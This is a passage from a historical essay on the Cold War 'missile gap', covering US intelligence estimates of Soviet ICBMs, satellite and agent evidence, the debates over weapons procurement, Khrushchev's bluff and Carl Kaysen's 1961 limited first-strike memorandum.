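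When testing resumed, launches on 2 February and 3 March 1961 confirmed that the Soviet Union had a new ICBM, the SS-7. A launch on 9 April revealed another, the SS-8. Both were successors to the SS-6, and the Hyland panel had seen no sign of any successor in 1959.

The accident may have influenced the estimates less than the launches that followed did. Proctor's memorandum on the disaster is dated 25 September 1961, four days after the agencies issued their new count.

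### Penkovsky's reports

Colonel Oleg Penkovsky, an officer in Soviet military intelligence, contacted the CIA and the British in August 1960 but did not meet his case officers until April 1961. A report dated 16 May, based on what he told them, described the missile gap as a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of a tremendous ICBM programme when it was practically nonexistent. He also warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles, because it could direct its whole economy to building them.

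In the spring of 1961 the CIA had good reasons to be cautious about Penkovsky. He was a new source, and his account of the ICBM force drew on what senior officers believed, not on his own count of launchers. The Soviet Union might also have planted him to persuade the United States to relax. The best evidence against this was the material he handed over, which by August 1962 included about 5,000 pages of Russian documents, many of which he had photographed at the headquarters of the marshal in charge of missiles and artillery. Such a collection would have been much harder to invent than a single false report, but the CIA did not yet have most of it in May 1961.

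The CIA had already begun to doubt its own figures. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), dated 8 May, stated that the agency had forecast the previous year that 150 ICBMs would be on launchers in mid-1961, and that a review under way might lead to some revision. Roland Inlow, Proctor's deputy, read the first of Penkovsky's reports and recognised that three years of urgent effort had produced very little evidence of ICBM production, deployment or training.

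The June estimate, issued three weeks after Penkovsky's report, still gave the Soviet Union 50 to 100 ICBMs. His report alone did not overturn a forecast that several agencies had defended for years. It became more valuable when the summer's photographs supported it, because the two kinds of evidence were unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. Cloud could hide launch pads from a camera, and an agent could be a plant, but neither problem would affect the other source. According to Gresham, the September estimate used some material from Penkovsky, whom the Soviet authorities later executed.

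### The estimate of September 1961

In early September the Hyland panel met again to consider the new evidence. It concluded that the Soviet Union had no more than 25 operational launch pads, though as many as 50 might be in use or under construction, and that its ICBMs did not give it an adequate first-strike capability.

The agencies issued NIE 11-8/1-61 on 21 September. The State Department's published text, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), put the current force at 10 to 25 launchers. The low figure allowed for a few launchers at Tyuratam and perhaps at Plesetsk, and the high figure allowed for a few other SS-6 complexes that nobody had found. The agencies believed they now had good intelligence on more than half of the areas where ICBM deployment was most likely.

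The later estimate described the newly found complexes in detail so that readers could "fully appreciate the quantity and quality" of the evidence. The June estimate had only hinted at the satellite photographs. Officials with the right clearances could now see why the count had fallen, which Allen Dulles had been unable to show the Senate in January 1960.

The estimators also used the photographs to forecast how many ICBM launchers the Soviets would have in mid-1963. They judged that Yur'ya had taken about two years to build and that later complexes might take 18 months, so any complex ready by mid-1963 had to be under construction by about the end of 1961. A typical complex had eight launchers. For the low forecast, they assumed that six complexes were under construction and that work on two more would start by the end of the year. Those eight complexes would add 64 launchers to an estimated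 ten existing ones, for a total of about 75. For the high forecast, they assumed eight complexes under construction and four more to come, which would add 96 launchers to an estimated 25 existing ones, for a total of about 125.

These assumptions were reasonable. The interpreters had found three complexes of the new type, or four counting Kostroma, in a little over half of the likely area. If the rest was similar, the total would have been about six to eight.

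The Air Force's intelligence chief rejected the new count and gave his own figures. The last row of the table repeats the number of launchers analysts later calculated.

| Source | 1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text, September 1961 | 10–25 | no substantial increase expected | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent | about 50 | about 100 | about 250 |
| **Later count** | **4** | **38** | **91** |

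The main text was still too high for 1961, but its forecast for mid-1963 was correct, a great improvement on the February 1960 forecast. The estimators did not expect a substantial increase until the second half of 1962, when they thought the new missile would be ready, but the force had already grown to 38 by the middle of that year. They had mentioned that the missile might be ready sooner, but the Air Force dissent, which said it could enter service in early 1962, was more accurate on the timing.

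In September 1961, CORONA had not yet given the United States the exact count of Soviet ballistic missiles that Schultz and colleagues credit it with. The agencies were not even sure about Plesetsk, the only place outside the test range where the Soviet Union ever deployed the SS-6. The Navy's intelligence chief thought the evidence pointed against it, and Parkinson and Potter report that photographs did not firmly identify the complex until 1962. The agencies could still be roughly right about the size of the force without confirming its one operational field site, because their photographs covered enough of the country.

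### Hidden sites and unsearched country

The Air Force could explain why the search had found so few missiles by saying that the Soviet Union might have hidden others or put them somewhere nobody had looked.

The photographs were good evidence against the first explanation. They showed about 50 fixed sites, with some 200 pads, for medium-range missiles in the western Soviet Union. Woods screened these sites from people on the ground, but interpreters found them from above. ICBMs needed much larger installations, so it was hard to believe that the Soviet Union had hidden its ICBM sites almost perfectly and its medium-range sites so badly. The medium-range sites also showed that the interpreters were not simply failing to see missiles. The search confirmed the old estimate of about 250 to 300 medium-range launchers but cut the ICBM estimate by three-quarters or more.

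The second explanation was stronger. The agencies had not suspected either Yoshkar-Ola or Kostroma before the photographs revealed them, and they admitted that there might be activity in other unsuspected places. But at eight launchers to a complex, the Air Force's figure of 50 would require about six undiscovered complexes. If the photographs covered half of the likely area, they had only about a 2 percent chance of missing all six. The main text's upper figure of 25 would require three complexes, and the chance of missing all three was about 13 percent. If SS-6 complexes had fewer launchers each, there would have to be more complexes, and the photographs would be less likely to miss them all.

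In its dissent, the Air Force gave reasons for thinking that the missing launchers existed:

- The SS-6 had been suitable for deployment for more than 18 months.
- The Soviet Union was still firing it.
- Engineers could adapt the new type of pad to launch it.
- Soviet foreign policy was aggressive, which suggested that the country had a substantial ICBM force.

The first two reasons had already misled the other agencies in 1960. In the main text, the estimators agreed that engineers could adapt the pads, but said they would have to redesign much of the equipment for handling and fuelling the missile. The estimators did not expect even Yur'ya, the most advanced of the confirmed complexes, to be finished until early 1962, so adapting its pads could not have provided launchers in mid-1961.

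Aggressive Soviet foreign policy was even weaker evidence of a large missile force, since a government that was bluffing might make the same demands as one that had many missiles. Penkovsky had described this kind of bluff. The new count soon became important in the Berlin crisis.

### Were later estimates too low?

Forecasts could still be wrong after satellites came into use. A photograph of a building site could show which launchers might be ready in two years, but not what Soviet leaders would order after that. In September 1961 the agencies declined to give a figure beyond mid-1963, and said there was a good chance that Soviet leaders had not yet made a definite decision. Later estimators had to look further ahead, and during the 1960s they often predicted too few ICBMs.

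In his 1974 *Foreign Policy* article "Is There a Strategic Arms Race?", Albert Wohlstetter argued that American intelligence had systematically underestimated Soviet missile deployment. He was answering the common belief that the United States had driven the arms race by repeatedly overestimating Soviet forces. His charge concerned forecasts, so it is compatible with the satellites' success in counting existing launchers. It also shows that the missile gap is poor evidence that the United States always exaggerated Soviet forces.

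His criticism helped bring about a formal challenge to the CIA. In 1976 the agency's director, George H. W. Bush, let outside experts examine the classified evidence and write their own assessment. One panel studied Soviet air defence at low altitude, another the accuracy of Soviet ICBMs, and a third Soviet strategic objectives. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became known as Team B. One of its members, Daniel Graham, had been the junior Army officer in the group that confirmed only one ICBM site in April 1960.

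Team B concluded that the estimates had consistently understated Soviet military power and misread Soviet intentions. It argued that Soviet leaders did not accept mutual deterrence and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. It also objected that the estimators had assumed there was no chance of advanced Soviet work on detecting submarines. This objection was reasonable, since a lack of evidence seldom justifies complete confidence. But the Air Force's arguments about hidden missiles had already shown how easily people can start planning for a threat just because nobody can rule it out.

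Team B predicted that the Soviet Union would have perhaps 500 of a new bomber, the Backfire, by early 1984, but the actual number that year was 235. Raymond Garthoff, the historian of the CIA's estimates, later judged that virtually all of Team B's criticisms had proved wrong, and that its corrections to specific estimates always made the threat look larger. Pipes and other defenders answered that evidence from after the Cold War had confirmed Team B's view of Soviet nuclear strategy.

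The political scientist Richard Betts thought the two sides were partly arguing about different questions. Soviet plans for fighting a nuclear war were clearly offensive, which almost nobody disputed. The CIA's defenders were talking about political aims, and there was much more evidence that Soviet leaders would do almost anything to avoid such a war. The size of the missile force could not settle that argument, because a government might want a large force either to win a war or to deter one.

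## Political rhetoric and weapons purchases

The Air Force approved full-scale production of the B-52 on 13 August 1952, according to Kirtland Air Force Base's *This Week in History*. That was almost two years before the Bison appeared over Moscow, so the bomber gap can explain at most how many B-52s the United States bought and how quickly, not why it bought them.

The first speed-up came in 1955, when Air Force Secretary Harold Talbott announced, after weeks of conflicting reports about Soviet air power, that B-52 production would accelerate by 35 percent. TIME reported that this would give the Air Force eleven groups, or 500 aircraft, by 1958 instead of 1959. Talbott seems to have acted a few weeks before the air show of 13 July, so the show probably did not prompt the decision.

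### The Symington hearings

Senator Stuart Symington, a Missouri Democrat who had been the first Secretary of the Air Force, opened hearings on American airpower on 16 April 1956. His subcommittee heard 100 witnesses. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Symington Subcommittee’s Airpower Findings* (1957) printed the majority's conclusions that the Soviet Union already had more heavy jet bombers in operational units than the United States, was building them faster, and would have the stronger long-range air force by 1958–60. The majority blamed an administration ceiling of about $35 billion a year on defence spending.

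General Curtis LeMay, then head of SAC, gave the most alarming testimony. Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012) quotes him as saying that the Soviet Union would be stronger from 1958 on, and that "if he is stronger, he may feel that he should attack". LeMay was comparing the two air forces' total strength, which RAND's analysts criticised as a mistake later that year. The majority also argued, more convincingly, that the United States needed a force that could absorb a surprise attack and still retaliate, and that SAC had too few bases to disperse its bombers safely. That argument would have held even if the Soviet Union had far fewer Bisons.

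The claim about production was probably wrong when the senators made it. Boeing was building about six B-52s a month in early 1956, according to TIME's *Defense Airplane Slowdown*, while the Army's intelligence chief later put Soviet Bison output at two or three a month. The claim about operational units is harder to dismiss, because the agencies credited the Soviet Union with about 40 Bisons at the start of 1956 and new B-52s took time to reach combat units.

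Counting only heavy bombers also made the United States look weaker than it was. The majority acknowledged that the United States had several times as many medium jet bombers as the Soviet Union. At the end of 1957, SAC had 1,285 medium B-47s and 243 B-52s. The B-47s needed tankers or overseas bases to reach Soviet targets, but they made up most of the American striking force.

The subcommittee split on party lines. In a minority report, *Dissenting View of Symington Airpower Report*, Saltonstall (1957) called the majority "unduly pessimistic" and argued that American air, naval and ground forces together were superior to the Soviet Union's. He also complained that the majority had given too little weight to the civilian heads of the Defense Department. The other Republican member agreed.

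### What the extra money bought

Shortly before the hearings, Defense Secretary Charles Wilson had raised the B-52 production goal from 17 a month to 20. In June 1956 LeMay asked for another $3.8 billion, which the New Zealand newspaper Press (1956) said he based on recent war exercises. Senate Democrats proposed about $1.2 billion more for the Air Force, and Republicans offered $500 million. Congress settled on roughly $900 million, although Wilson said he would have asked for the money if the Air Force had needed it.

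*The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy* (Condit 1998), the official history of the Joint Chiefs for 1955–56, notes that Congress took the unusual step in that year's budget of accelerating a programme that a subordinate commander wanted but the Air Force chief of staff had not endorsed. The description fits LeMay and the B-52. The chief of staff, General Nathan Twining, did want more bombers, however. He told the subcommittee that he had requested six more wings, about 300 B-52s, and that the Joint Chiefs had held up the request for months.

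In 1957, a year after the hearings, Wilson cut the bomber production goal to 15 a month, lower than it had been before the hearings, and said that intelligence had overrated Soviet production. He also cut the goal for jet tankers from 20 a month to 15, although TIME reported a serious shortage of them. A smaller Soviet bomber force was no reason to leave American bombers short of tankers, so he probably also wanted to save money.

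Boeing eventually built 744 B-52s. Plans made in 1960 called for 630 in service by mid-1962, enough for fourteen groups of 45. That is three more groups than Talbott announced in 1955 and about half the increase Twining wanted. The bomber gap may account for those three groups and some of the haste.

The bomber gap had little effect on total spending. The service chiefs testified that they would need about $48 billion for fiscal 1958, but the administration asked Congress for $36.1 billion. By Condit's figures, this was nearly $1.5 billion more than the previous year's appropriation.

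### Missiles after Sputnik

The American ICBM programme also began before the missile gap it was later meant to close. Eisenhower gave ICBM research the highest national priority in September 1955. The next volume of the official history, Fairchild's *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy*, describes how the programme grew after Sputnik.

Within six weeks of the launch, the services had submitted about twenty proposals costing $4 billion to $5 billion. Representative George Mahon opened emergency hearings on the missile programmes and complained that the administration "has not reacted as boldly as it should", according to TIME's *DEFENSE*.

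The services used the alarm to promote their own weapons. In March 1958 Neil McElroy, Wilson's successor, asked the Joint Chiefs how to divide a limited budget supplement. The Army wanted $682 million for Nike-Zeus, its planned missile defence system, and only $83 million for Polaris, the Navy's planned submarine-launched missile. The Navy wanted $400 million for Polaris, only $108 million for Nike-Zeus, and nothing for the Air Force's Titan ICBM. The chiefs all had the same intelligence on Soviet missiles. Their requests for their own services totalled more than $3.2 billion, and the administration requested $1.59 billion.

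The missile programmes still grew a great deal over the next few years. The table's figures for 1957 and 1960 come from Fairchild. The last two columns show Eisenhower's plans as he left office and the largest force the United States deployed.

| Missile | Plan in December 1957 | Plan in January 1960 | Eisenhower's last budget, January 1961 | Largest force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | 9 squadrons | 13 squadrons | 13 squadrons | 13 squadrons |
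| Titan | 4 squadrons | 14 squadrons | 14 squadrons | 12 squadrons |
| Minuteman | no number set | no agreed number | 540 missiles | 1,000 missiles |
| Polaris | 3 submarines | 12 submarines, with early work on 3 more | 19 submarines | 41 submarines |

Atlas and Titan were large liquid-fuelled missiles, with about ten to a squadron. Minuteman was much cheaper, and its solid fuel let crews keep it ready to fire in an underground silo.

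Eisenhower raised the total number of Atlas and Titan squadrons from 13 to 20 in December 1958, when the agencies still thought the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs in 1961 or 1962. He raised it again, to 27, on 13 January 1960. That month, his Defense Secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress there was no missile gap.

The two decisions were less contradictory than they look. In the estimate they were then completing, the agencies projected that the Soviet Union would have 250 to 350 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1962, while later American plans called for only 153 Atlas and Titan missiles by that date. Gates could still deny a gap in overall strength because SAC would also have almost 1,500 bombers and the Navy nine Polaris submarines.

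The United States also placed 105 shorter-range missiles in Europe: 60 Thors in Britain, 30 Jupiters in Italy and 15 Jupiters in Turkey. Fairchild thinks the motives for these deployments were probably more political and psychological than military. The dates support this view, since the missiles in Turkey became operational between November 1961 and March 1962, after the agencies had cut their count of Soviet ICBMs.

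### Alert and dispersal

SAC's measures to protect its bombers depended less on the missile count. SAC had been working on ground alert since the mid-1950s. In December 1957 the Defense Department reported that 157 bombers could take off with thirty minutes to two hours of warning, and it expected that number to reach 517 a year later. SAC could expect that much warning of a bomber attack, but not of a missile attack.

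General Thomas Power, who had succeeded LeMay at SAC, argued in March 1959 for an airborne alert, which would keep some loaded bombers in the air at all times so that no missile could catch them on the ground. In a public speech in January 1960, he said that about 300 Soviet missiles could virtually wipe out America's nuclear striking force within half an hour.

Power's case for an airborne alert depended on the Soviet Union having hundreds of missiles soon. Such an alert wears out aircraft and crews, so it makes sense mainly if an attack with almost no warning is a serious possibility. Eisenhower's administration paid for training and spare parts but did not order a permanent alert on the scale Power wanted. By 1961 SAC was regularly keeping about a dozen B-52s in the air. Kennedy raised the share of bombers on ground alert from a third to half.

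### Eisenhower's resistance

The Gaither panel had asked for measures costing about $44 billion over five years. The Treasury, the Budget Bureau and the Council of Economic Advisers thought the cost would be far higher, and warned that the full programme would require either sharp tax increases or large deficits. Eisenhower adopted parts of it but refused a crash effort. Donald Quarles, the Deputy Defense Secretary, questioned the panel's goal of 600 Atlas and Titan missiles because the better Minuteman was on its way. The administration also repeatedly refused to put Nike-Zeus into production because decoys or a large salvo could overwhelm it.

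Eisenhower's main argument was that Soviet missiles would not outmatch American bombers in the next few years, which he could believe without a low estimate of those missiles. Early in 1959 Twining, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told him that SAC was four times as large as its Soviet counterpart and "ten times as good". This did not fully answer critics, who feared that missiles would destroy the bombers on the ground. Eisenhower's argument was stronger when he combined it with ground alert, dispersal and Polaris.

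President Eisenhower also had reason to distrust the forecasts. His staff secretary, General Andrew Goodpaster, looked into what had become of the bomber gap. John Eisenhower prepared a comparison for Goodpaster, which showed how sharply the bomber forecast for 1960 had fallen in a single year. The same agencies had made the missile forecast, with similar assumptions about what the Soviet Union needed, so it was fair to suspect that they had repeated the mistake, though the bomber error did not prove it.

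The president could not easily share his evidence because the U-2 flights violated Soviet airspace. Soviet radar had tracked them from the start, but a public American admission would have forced Khrushchev to respond. After a U-2 was shot down in May 1960, the aircraft was no longer secret, but the CORONA satellites still were.

The photographs could not rule out a large missile force until the summer of 1961. If Eisenhower had published every picture in 1960, the Air Force could still have replied that the missiles were somewhere else. The popular account that he knew the gap was false and kept silent only to protect these secrets therefore overstates what the photographs could prove.

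### Leaks and columns

The estimates were secret, but parts of them reached the newspapers. At a panel discussion recorded in the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian Timothy Naftali said that the Air Force deliberately leaked its own figures, which were based on the wildest assumptions about Soviet ICBMs. Joseph Alsop and other columnists then used the leaks to attack the administration.

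In October 1959 Alsop wrote that classified intelligence put the Soviet force as high as 1,500 ICBMs by 1963, compared with 130 American ones. His Soviet figure was more than twice what the Air Force itself forecast a few months later for mid-1963. He could have reached it by adding 500 missiles a year to the 500 that the agencies had said were possible in 1961. His American figure matched the December 1957 plan, which Eisenhower had enlarged ten months before the column appeared.

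Thomas Lanphier, the Convair executive who had disputed the CIA's count of Soviet missile tests, had worked for Symington at the Air Force in the late 1940s. Symington took up Lanphier's argument and pressed it on Allen Dulles and Eisenhower in August 1958. Convair stood to gain from a larger order for the Atlas, and Symington had presidential ambitions. These interests do not show that either man was insincere, but Symington, a senator with access to secret testimony, was relying on a missile manufacturer's executive for the claim that the CIA was wrong.

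In a 1968 talking paper for the CIA, now in the agency's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), Howard Stoertz argued that the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. He blamed the shock of Soviet successes in 1957 and other people's public comparisons of forecasts of Soviet forces with American plans. The agencies did not publish their estimates or make such comparisons. Stoertz had helped write the estimates and had an interest in defending them, but he conceded that they were grossly too high. Without the figure of 500, critics would have had much less to compare with American plans.

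### Kennedy and the missile gap

Senator John F. Kennedy used the phrase "missile gap" in a Senate speech on 14 August 1958, its first recorded use according to the Oxford English Dictionary. He said the country could have afforded to close the gap and still could. He was running for re-election that year, and the theme fitted his wider complaint that the country had stagnated under Eisenhower. It was also consistent with the secret estimate that the intelligence agencies issued that month.

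Kennedy kept using the issue in the 1960 presidential campaign, although he sometimes put it more cautiously. In one statement, read out at the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library, he said he wanted to avoid conflicting claims about dates and numbers. He argued that the country could not be certain of its security, and that in an age of uncertainty "I want us to err on the side of security". The intelligence officers who hedged towards the worst plausible case had reasoned in much the same way. A count of existing missiles could not refute his argument, because the future would always be uncertain.

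Eisenhower arranged secret briefings for Kennedy and his running mate, Lyndon Johnson. Allen Dulles briefed both men in July 1960, and Kennedy also heard from the military. Kennedy continued to talk about the gap, and some historians conclude that he knew it did not exist but found the claim too useful to give up.

That conclusion assumes that the briefers could have told Kennedy it was false. Stoertz's paper says that the estimate of 140 to 200 Soviet launchers for mid-1961 had not changed substantially by the election. The agencies had disagreed sharply in August, but even the Army and Navy expected about 50 launchers. Dulles reportedly told Kennedy that it was for the Pentagon to say which country was ahead. An accurate briefing on the agencies' views would have shown Kennedy that they disagreed about the size of the gap, but not that the Soviet Union would soon have only four launchers.

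Kennedy's reported reaction to a briefing after the election suggests that he had at least partly believed in the missile gap. When the scientist Jerome Wiesner told him it was a fiction, Kennedy is said to have answered with a single expletive, more in anger than in relief. He may have been angry because someone had misled him, or because he would now have to explain himself. He probably knew during the campaign that experts doubted the claim, and had little reason to press them for a clear answer.

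### McNamara's briefing

The new Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara, went through the satellite photographs himself in his first weeks in office. On 6 February 1961, in a briefing he thought was off the record, he told reporters that there was no missile gap or that any gap favoured the United States. They rushed to publish the story. Two days later Kennedy said it was too early to judge.

McNamara was right, but the intelligence agencies did not yet agree with him. On 14 February Sherman Kent, the head of the CIA's Office of National Estimates, drafted a note to help Dulles brief Congress. In the draft, which Stoertz later attached to his history, Kent called the evidence on Soviet missile production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal". He wrote that the agencies would have preferred to give no numbers at all, but that they had to give some because the ICBM was such an important threat.

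Kennedy enlarged the missile programme on 28 March, almost six months before the agencies sharply lowered their count. He added ten Polaris submarines to Eisenhower's 19. He put off a plan to carry 90 Minutemen on trains and replaced them with 150 in silos, which brought the planned total to 600. He also cancelled two of the fourteen Titan squadrons.

These choices match RAND's advice more closely than the missile count. Submarines at sea and missiles in separate silos were much harder to destroy than bombers on open airfields. A government worried only about having fewer missiles than the Soviet Union would have had no reason to cancel any Titans. But the need for protected weapons does not explain why the United States bought 1,000 Minutemen and 41 submarines, most of them after September 1961.

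### Why the United States built so many missiles

McNamara said in a speech in San Francisco in September 1967 that the United States would not have needed to build so large an arsenal if it had had more accurate information about planned Soviet forces. President Johnson had said earlier that year that satellite photographs showed American guesses had been far off and that the country had built things it did not need.

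McNamara said in his speech that the Soviet Union had very few operational ICBMs in 1961, and that his department knew this. But the Soviet Union had the factories to build many more, and he had no way of knowing that it would not, so he prepared for the worst plausible case. He insisted that the decision had been justified on the information he had. People sometimes misread the speech as an admission that the missile gap caused the American build-up.

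In *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), the political scientist Desmond Ball argued that the numbers of Minuteman and Polaris missiles came from bargaining between McNamara, the services, the White House and Congress, not from strategic calculation. The administration had won office by promising to close a missile gap, and Ball pointed out that its large programmes went ahead after the gap had disappeared.

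Fred Kaplan told a story at the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library that supports Ball. The White House wanted 600 Minuteman missiles, the Joint Chiefs 2,000 and SAC 10,000. McNamara chose 1,000, and when Kennedy asked why, he answered, "That's all I can get the Chiefs down to." McNamara was already cancelling more than a dozen of the services' other projects, and Kaplan thinks he judged that the services would not accept a lower figure. The account is second-hand, but it is hard to reconcile with a number based on Soviet plans.

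Fairchild lists the forces that each service proposed in 1960 for mid-1965. The Air Force, which had the highest estimates of Soviet missiles, wanted 1,450 Minutemen. The Army and Navy both expected only about 200 Soviet ICBMs in mid-1963, yet the Army wanted 800 Minutemen and the Navy only 400. The difference between those two proposals cannot have come from the Soviet count. The Navy had a competing missile in Polaris, which would help to explain its lower figure. Since the Army wanted 800 Minutemen while expecting so few Soviet missiles, an accurate count would probably not have reduced the American force to a few hundred.

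Another difficulty with McNamara's explanation is that by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States. If he had known in 1961 what it would build over the decade, he might still have wanted as many Minutemen, only later. His argument is stronger if the Soviet build-up was partly a response to the American one, because a smaller American programme might then have led to a smaller Soviet one. Kaplan raised this possibility at the panel but added that others think the Soviet Union would have built the missiles anyway.

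The wrong estimates explain the earlier purchases better than the later ones. Eisenhower more than doubled the planned number of Atlas and Titan squadrons while the agencies were forecasting hundreds of Soviet missiles, and he probably would not have bought so many of these awkward weapons otherwise. The forecasts also helped speed up Polaris. Their main effect on Minuteman was probably indirect, through the strong bargaining position they gave the Air Force and the promise they led Kennedy to make.

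Better intelligence may still have helped to limit the final number. The historian John Prados argued at the panel that the United States cut back Minuteman because it discovered there was no gap. That is plausible if one compares the final 1,000 missiles with the number the Chiefs and SAC had requested, since McNamara could hardly have resisted them if the Soviet Union had actually had hundreds of missiles in 1961.

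Kennedy asked more than once for a study of the origins of the missile gap, and received one of about 24 pages in May 1963. Naftali suspects that Kennedy was less interested in the history than in finding an argument for buying fewer Minuteman missiles.

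## What leaders did once the balance was known, 1961–1962

Soviet leaders already knew they had very few ICBMs when the American agencies cut their count of Soviet ICBM launchers in September 1961. Their situation changed a month later, when an American official made it plain in public that Washington knew it too.

### Why Khrushchev bluffed

At the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library panel, the historian Timothy Naftali drew on some records that Russia has opened from the Presidium, or Politburo, the small group that led the Soviet Communist Party. He said Khrushchev returned from a visit to the United States in late 1959 convinced that the Soviet Union was spending too much on its armed forces and too little on consumers. Khrushchev decided to cut conventional forces and rely on strategic missiles that would take several years to develop. According to Naftali, this in effect meant choosing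 to be behind, which Khrushchev then had to hide.

Some American analysts had argued that a hostile Soviet Union would build as many missiles as it could. The records describe a poorer country with other worries. Its leaders discussed whether apartment buildings should have a fifth or a sixth floor, and there was concern that balconies would collapse under the crowds watching the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin drive past.

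Naftali thinks Khrushchev bluffed because he feared that the United States would exploit Soviet weakness if it found out. According to him, the Russian records clearly show that Soviet leaders feared an American attack and were not seeking the ability to disarm the United States. But the decision of late 1959 cannot explain how the bluff began, since Khrushchev had already announced mass production of ICBMs in February 1959. It better explains why he kept bluffing in 1960.

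Khrushchev may also have known how well his bluff was working. The historian John Prados told the same panel that Soviet intelligence had recruited William Whalen, an Army colonel who worked for the Joint Chiefs of Staff and could read the National Intelligence Estimates. If Whalen's reports reached Khrushchev, he knew that the Americans expected him to have hundreds of missiles. Prados assumed that the reports reached him, but Whalen's access to the estimates does not prove it.

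Khrushchev's bluff benefited him mainly because no American president could safely call it without good intelligence. Until the United States had that intelligence, he could make demands as if he led the stronger country. It is harder to point to anything he obtained this way. In June 1961 he demanded a German peace treaty by December that would make West Berlin a neutral "free city", but the Western governments did not agree.

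Naftali believes Khrushchev did not understand that his boasts encouraged the United States to build up its forces and shift the balance further against him. By the time satellites showed he was bluffing, he faced a larger American force than he might have if he had kept quiet.

### Kaysen's plan for a limited first strike

The treaty demand, and the wall that divided Berlin from August, made American officials reconsider what they would do if fighting broke out there. The United States had one plan for nuclear war, the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962, or SIOP-62. Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist who had recently joined Kennedy's National Security Council staff, argued that the plan was badly suited to the crisis in a top-secret memorandum of 5 September, *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (Kaysen, 1961).

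SIOP-62 called for attacks on cities, bomber bases and missile bases in the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe. Its planners expected the full force to kill 54 percent of the Soviet population, counting only deaths in the first 72 hours. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) puts estimated deaths in China at 104 million. Kaysen asked whether such an attack was really an appropriate next step if Soviet troops drove back three Western divisions on the road to Berlin.

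Kaysen was also worried about false alarms. If SAC launched its bombers on a mistaken warning, they could fly for about six hours before reaching the line where they had to turn back unless ordered to continue. After returning, they would need about eight hours before they could take off again. He feared that the Soviet Union might exploit this with a feint, and that American leaders might refuse to accept that an alarm was false because recalling the bombers would leave the United States temporarily weaker.

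His alternative was a small surprise attack on the Soviet weapons that could reach the United States. He estimated its size in four steps:

1. He counted 88 aim points: 46 home bases for heavy and medium bombers, 26 staging bases that the bombers would use on the way to America, and 16 points at no more than eight ICBM sites.
2. He left the staging bases for an hour later, which reduced the first wave to 62 points.
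3. He assumed that 21 bombers could each hit two nearby points, so that 41 bombers could cover all 62.
4. He allowed for the loss of a quarter of the force on the way, which raised the number of bombers to 55.

The bombers would cross the Soviet border separately at low altitude, where radar was unlikely to detect them, and drop all their bombs within 15 minutes. Kaysen ruled out missiles for the first wave. The United States would have only 189 ballistic missiles over the next eight or nine months, and he thought them too unreliable and too hard to coordinate.

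| | SIOP-62, full force | Kaysen's first strike |
|---|---|---|
| Aim points | 1,077 | 88 |
| Aircraft and missiles | about 2,300 | 55 bombers, before follow-on attacks |
| Expected Soviet deaths | 54 percent of the population | probably not much over 500,000 in the first raid |
| Expected American deaths | at least 16 million | 5–13 million if only a few megatons hit cities |

The last figure was the plan's weak point. Kaysen put the full Soviet force at 1,000 to 2,000 megatons, and bombers carried more than three-quarters of the total in his worked example. Even if the first raid destroyed almost all of it, the United States might still lose New York and Chicago. He hoped that Soviet leaders would spare American cities if the raid had spared theirs and a large American force remained in reserve, but he admitted that whether this would persuade them was "a matter of speculation".

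Europe was even more exposed. Kaysen listed another 25 aim points near the western Soviet border, apparently missile sites that threatened European cities, and suggested that fighters and carrier aircraft could attack them after the first wave. Two weeks later the agencies reported about twice as many such sites as he had listed aim points.

### The same count from the other side

The corrected count removed the fear that Soviet missiles would soon destroy SAC on the ground, but it also meant that an American first strike would have far fewer missiles to destroy.

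A calculation shows how much difference this made. SIOP planners expected an average 87 percent chance that at least one weapon would explode at each aim point. Suppose an American attack had the same chance of destroying each Soviet launcher, independently of the others.

| Soviet launchers | Source of the number | Expected to survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | Low end of the February 1960 forecast for mid-1961 | 18 | practically zero |
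| 52 | ICBMs in Kaysen's example of the Soviet force | 7 | less than 0.1% |
| 25 | High end of the September 1961 estimate | 3 | 3% |
| 10 | Low end of the September 1961 estimate | 1 | 25% |
| 4 | Actual launchers in mid-1961 | 0.5 | 57% |

No sensible planner would have expected to destroy every launcher if there were 140, but with four, the attacker would have had a slightly better than even chance. That is still a terrible gamble, because Kaysen assumed that each ICBM carried seven megatons, and the calculation leaves out the bombers and submarines. It also treats failures as independent, although one radar operator who spotted the raid early could have saved many launchers at once. Kaysen put little trust in the SIOP's percentages.

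He wrote his memorandum two weeks before the agencies issued their new estimate, but he already knew there were few ICBM sites. In a 1986 interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, he said this was an important reason for thinking such a plan made sense at all. He added that he had not been very confident in it and called it a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

The growth of the American missile force also made a first strike look more feasible. According to The American Prospect (1994), some senior Air Force and CIA officials apparently believed in July 1961 that the United States would have enough missile superiority for a successful first strike in late 1963. But the Soviet Union had 91 launchers by mid-1963, so a strike that year would have had to hit many more targets than one in 1961.

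### How the government received the plan

Major William Y. Smith summarized Kaysen's paper for General Maxwell Taylor, the president's military adviser, under the same title, *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961). Taylor gave the summary to Kennedy on 19 September. According to Burr (2001), in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*, Taylor sent the Joint Chiefs a list of questions the same day that evidently reflected the president's concerns. They included whether a limited first strike was feasible, whether an attack could leave out cities or China, and what effect a false alarm would have.

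Kennedy met General Power, the head of SAC, the next day. Power doubted the new intelligence that the Soviet Union had only about 20 ICBM pads, and wanted to resume U-2 flights to look for more. He also said that if general nuclear war was inevitable, the United States should strike first once it had located the main Soviet nuclear targets. But if there were many hidden missiles, as he suspected, an American first strike would fail to destroy them.

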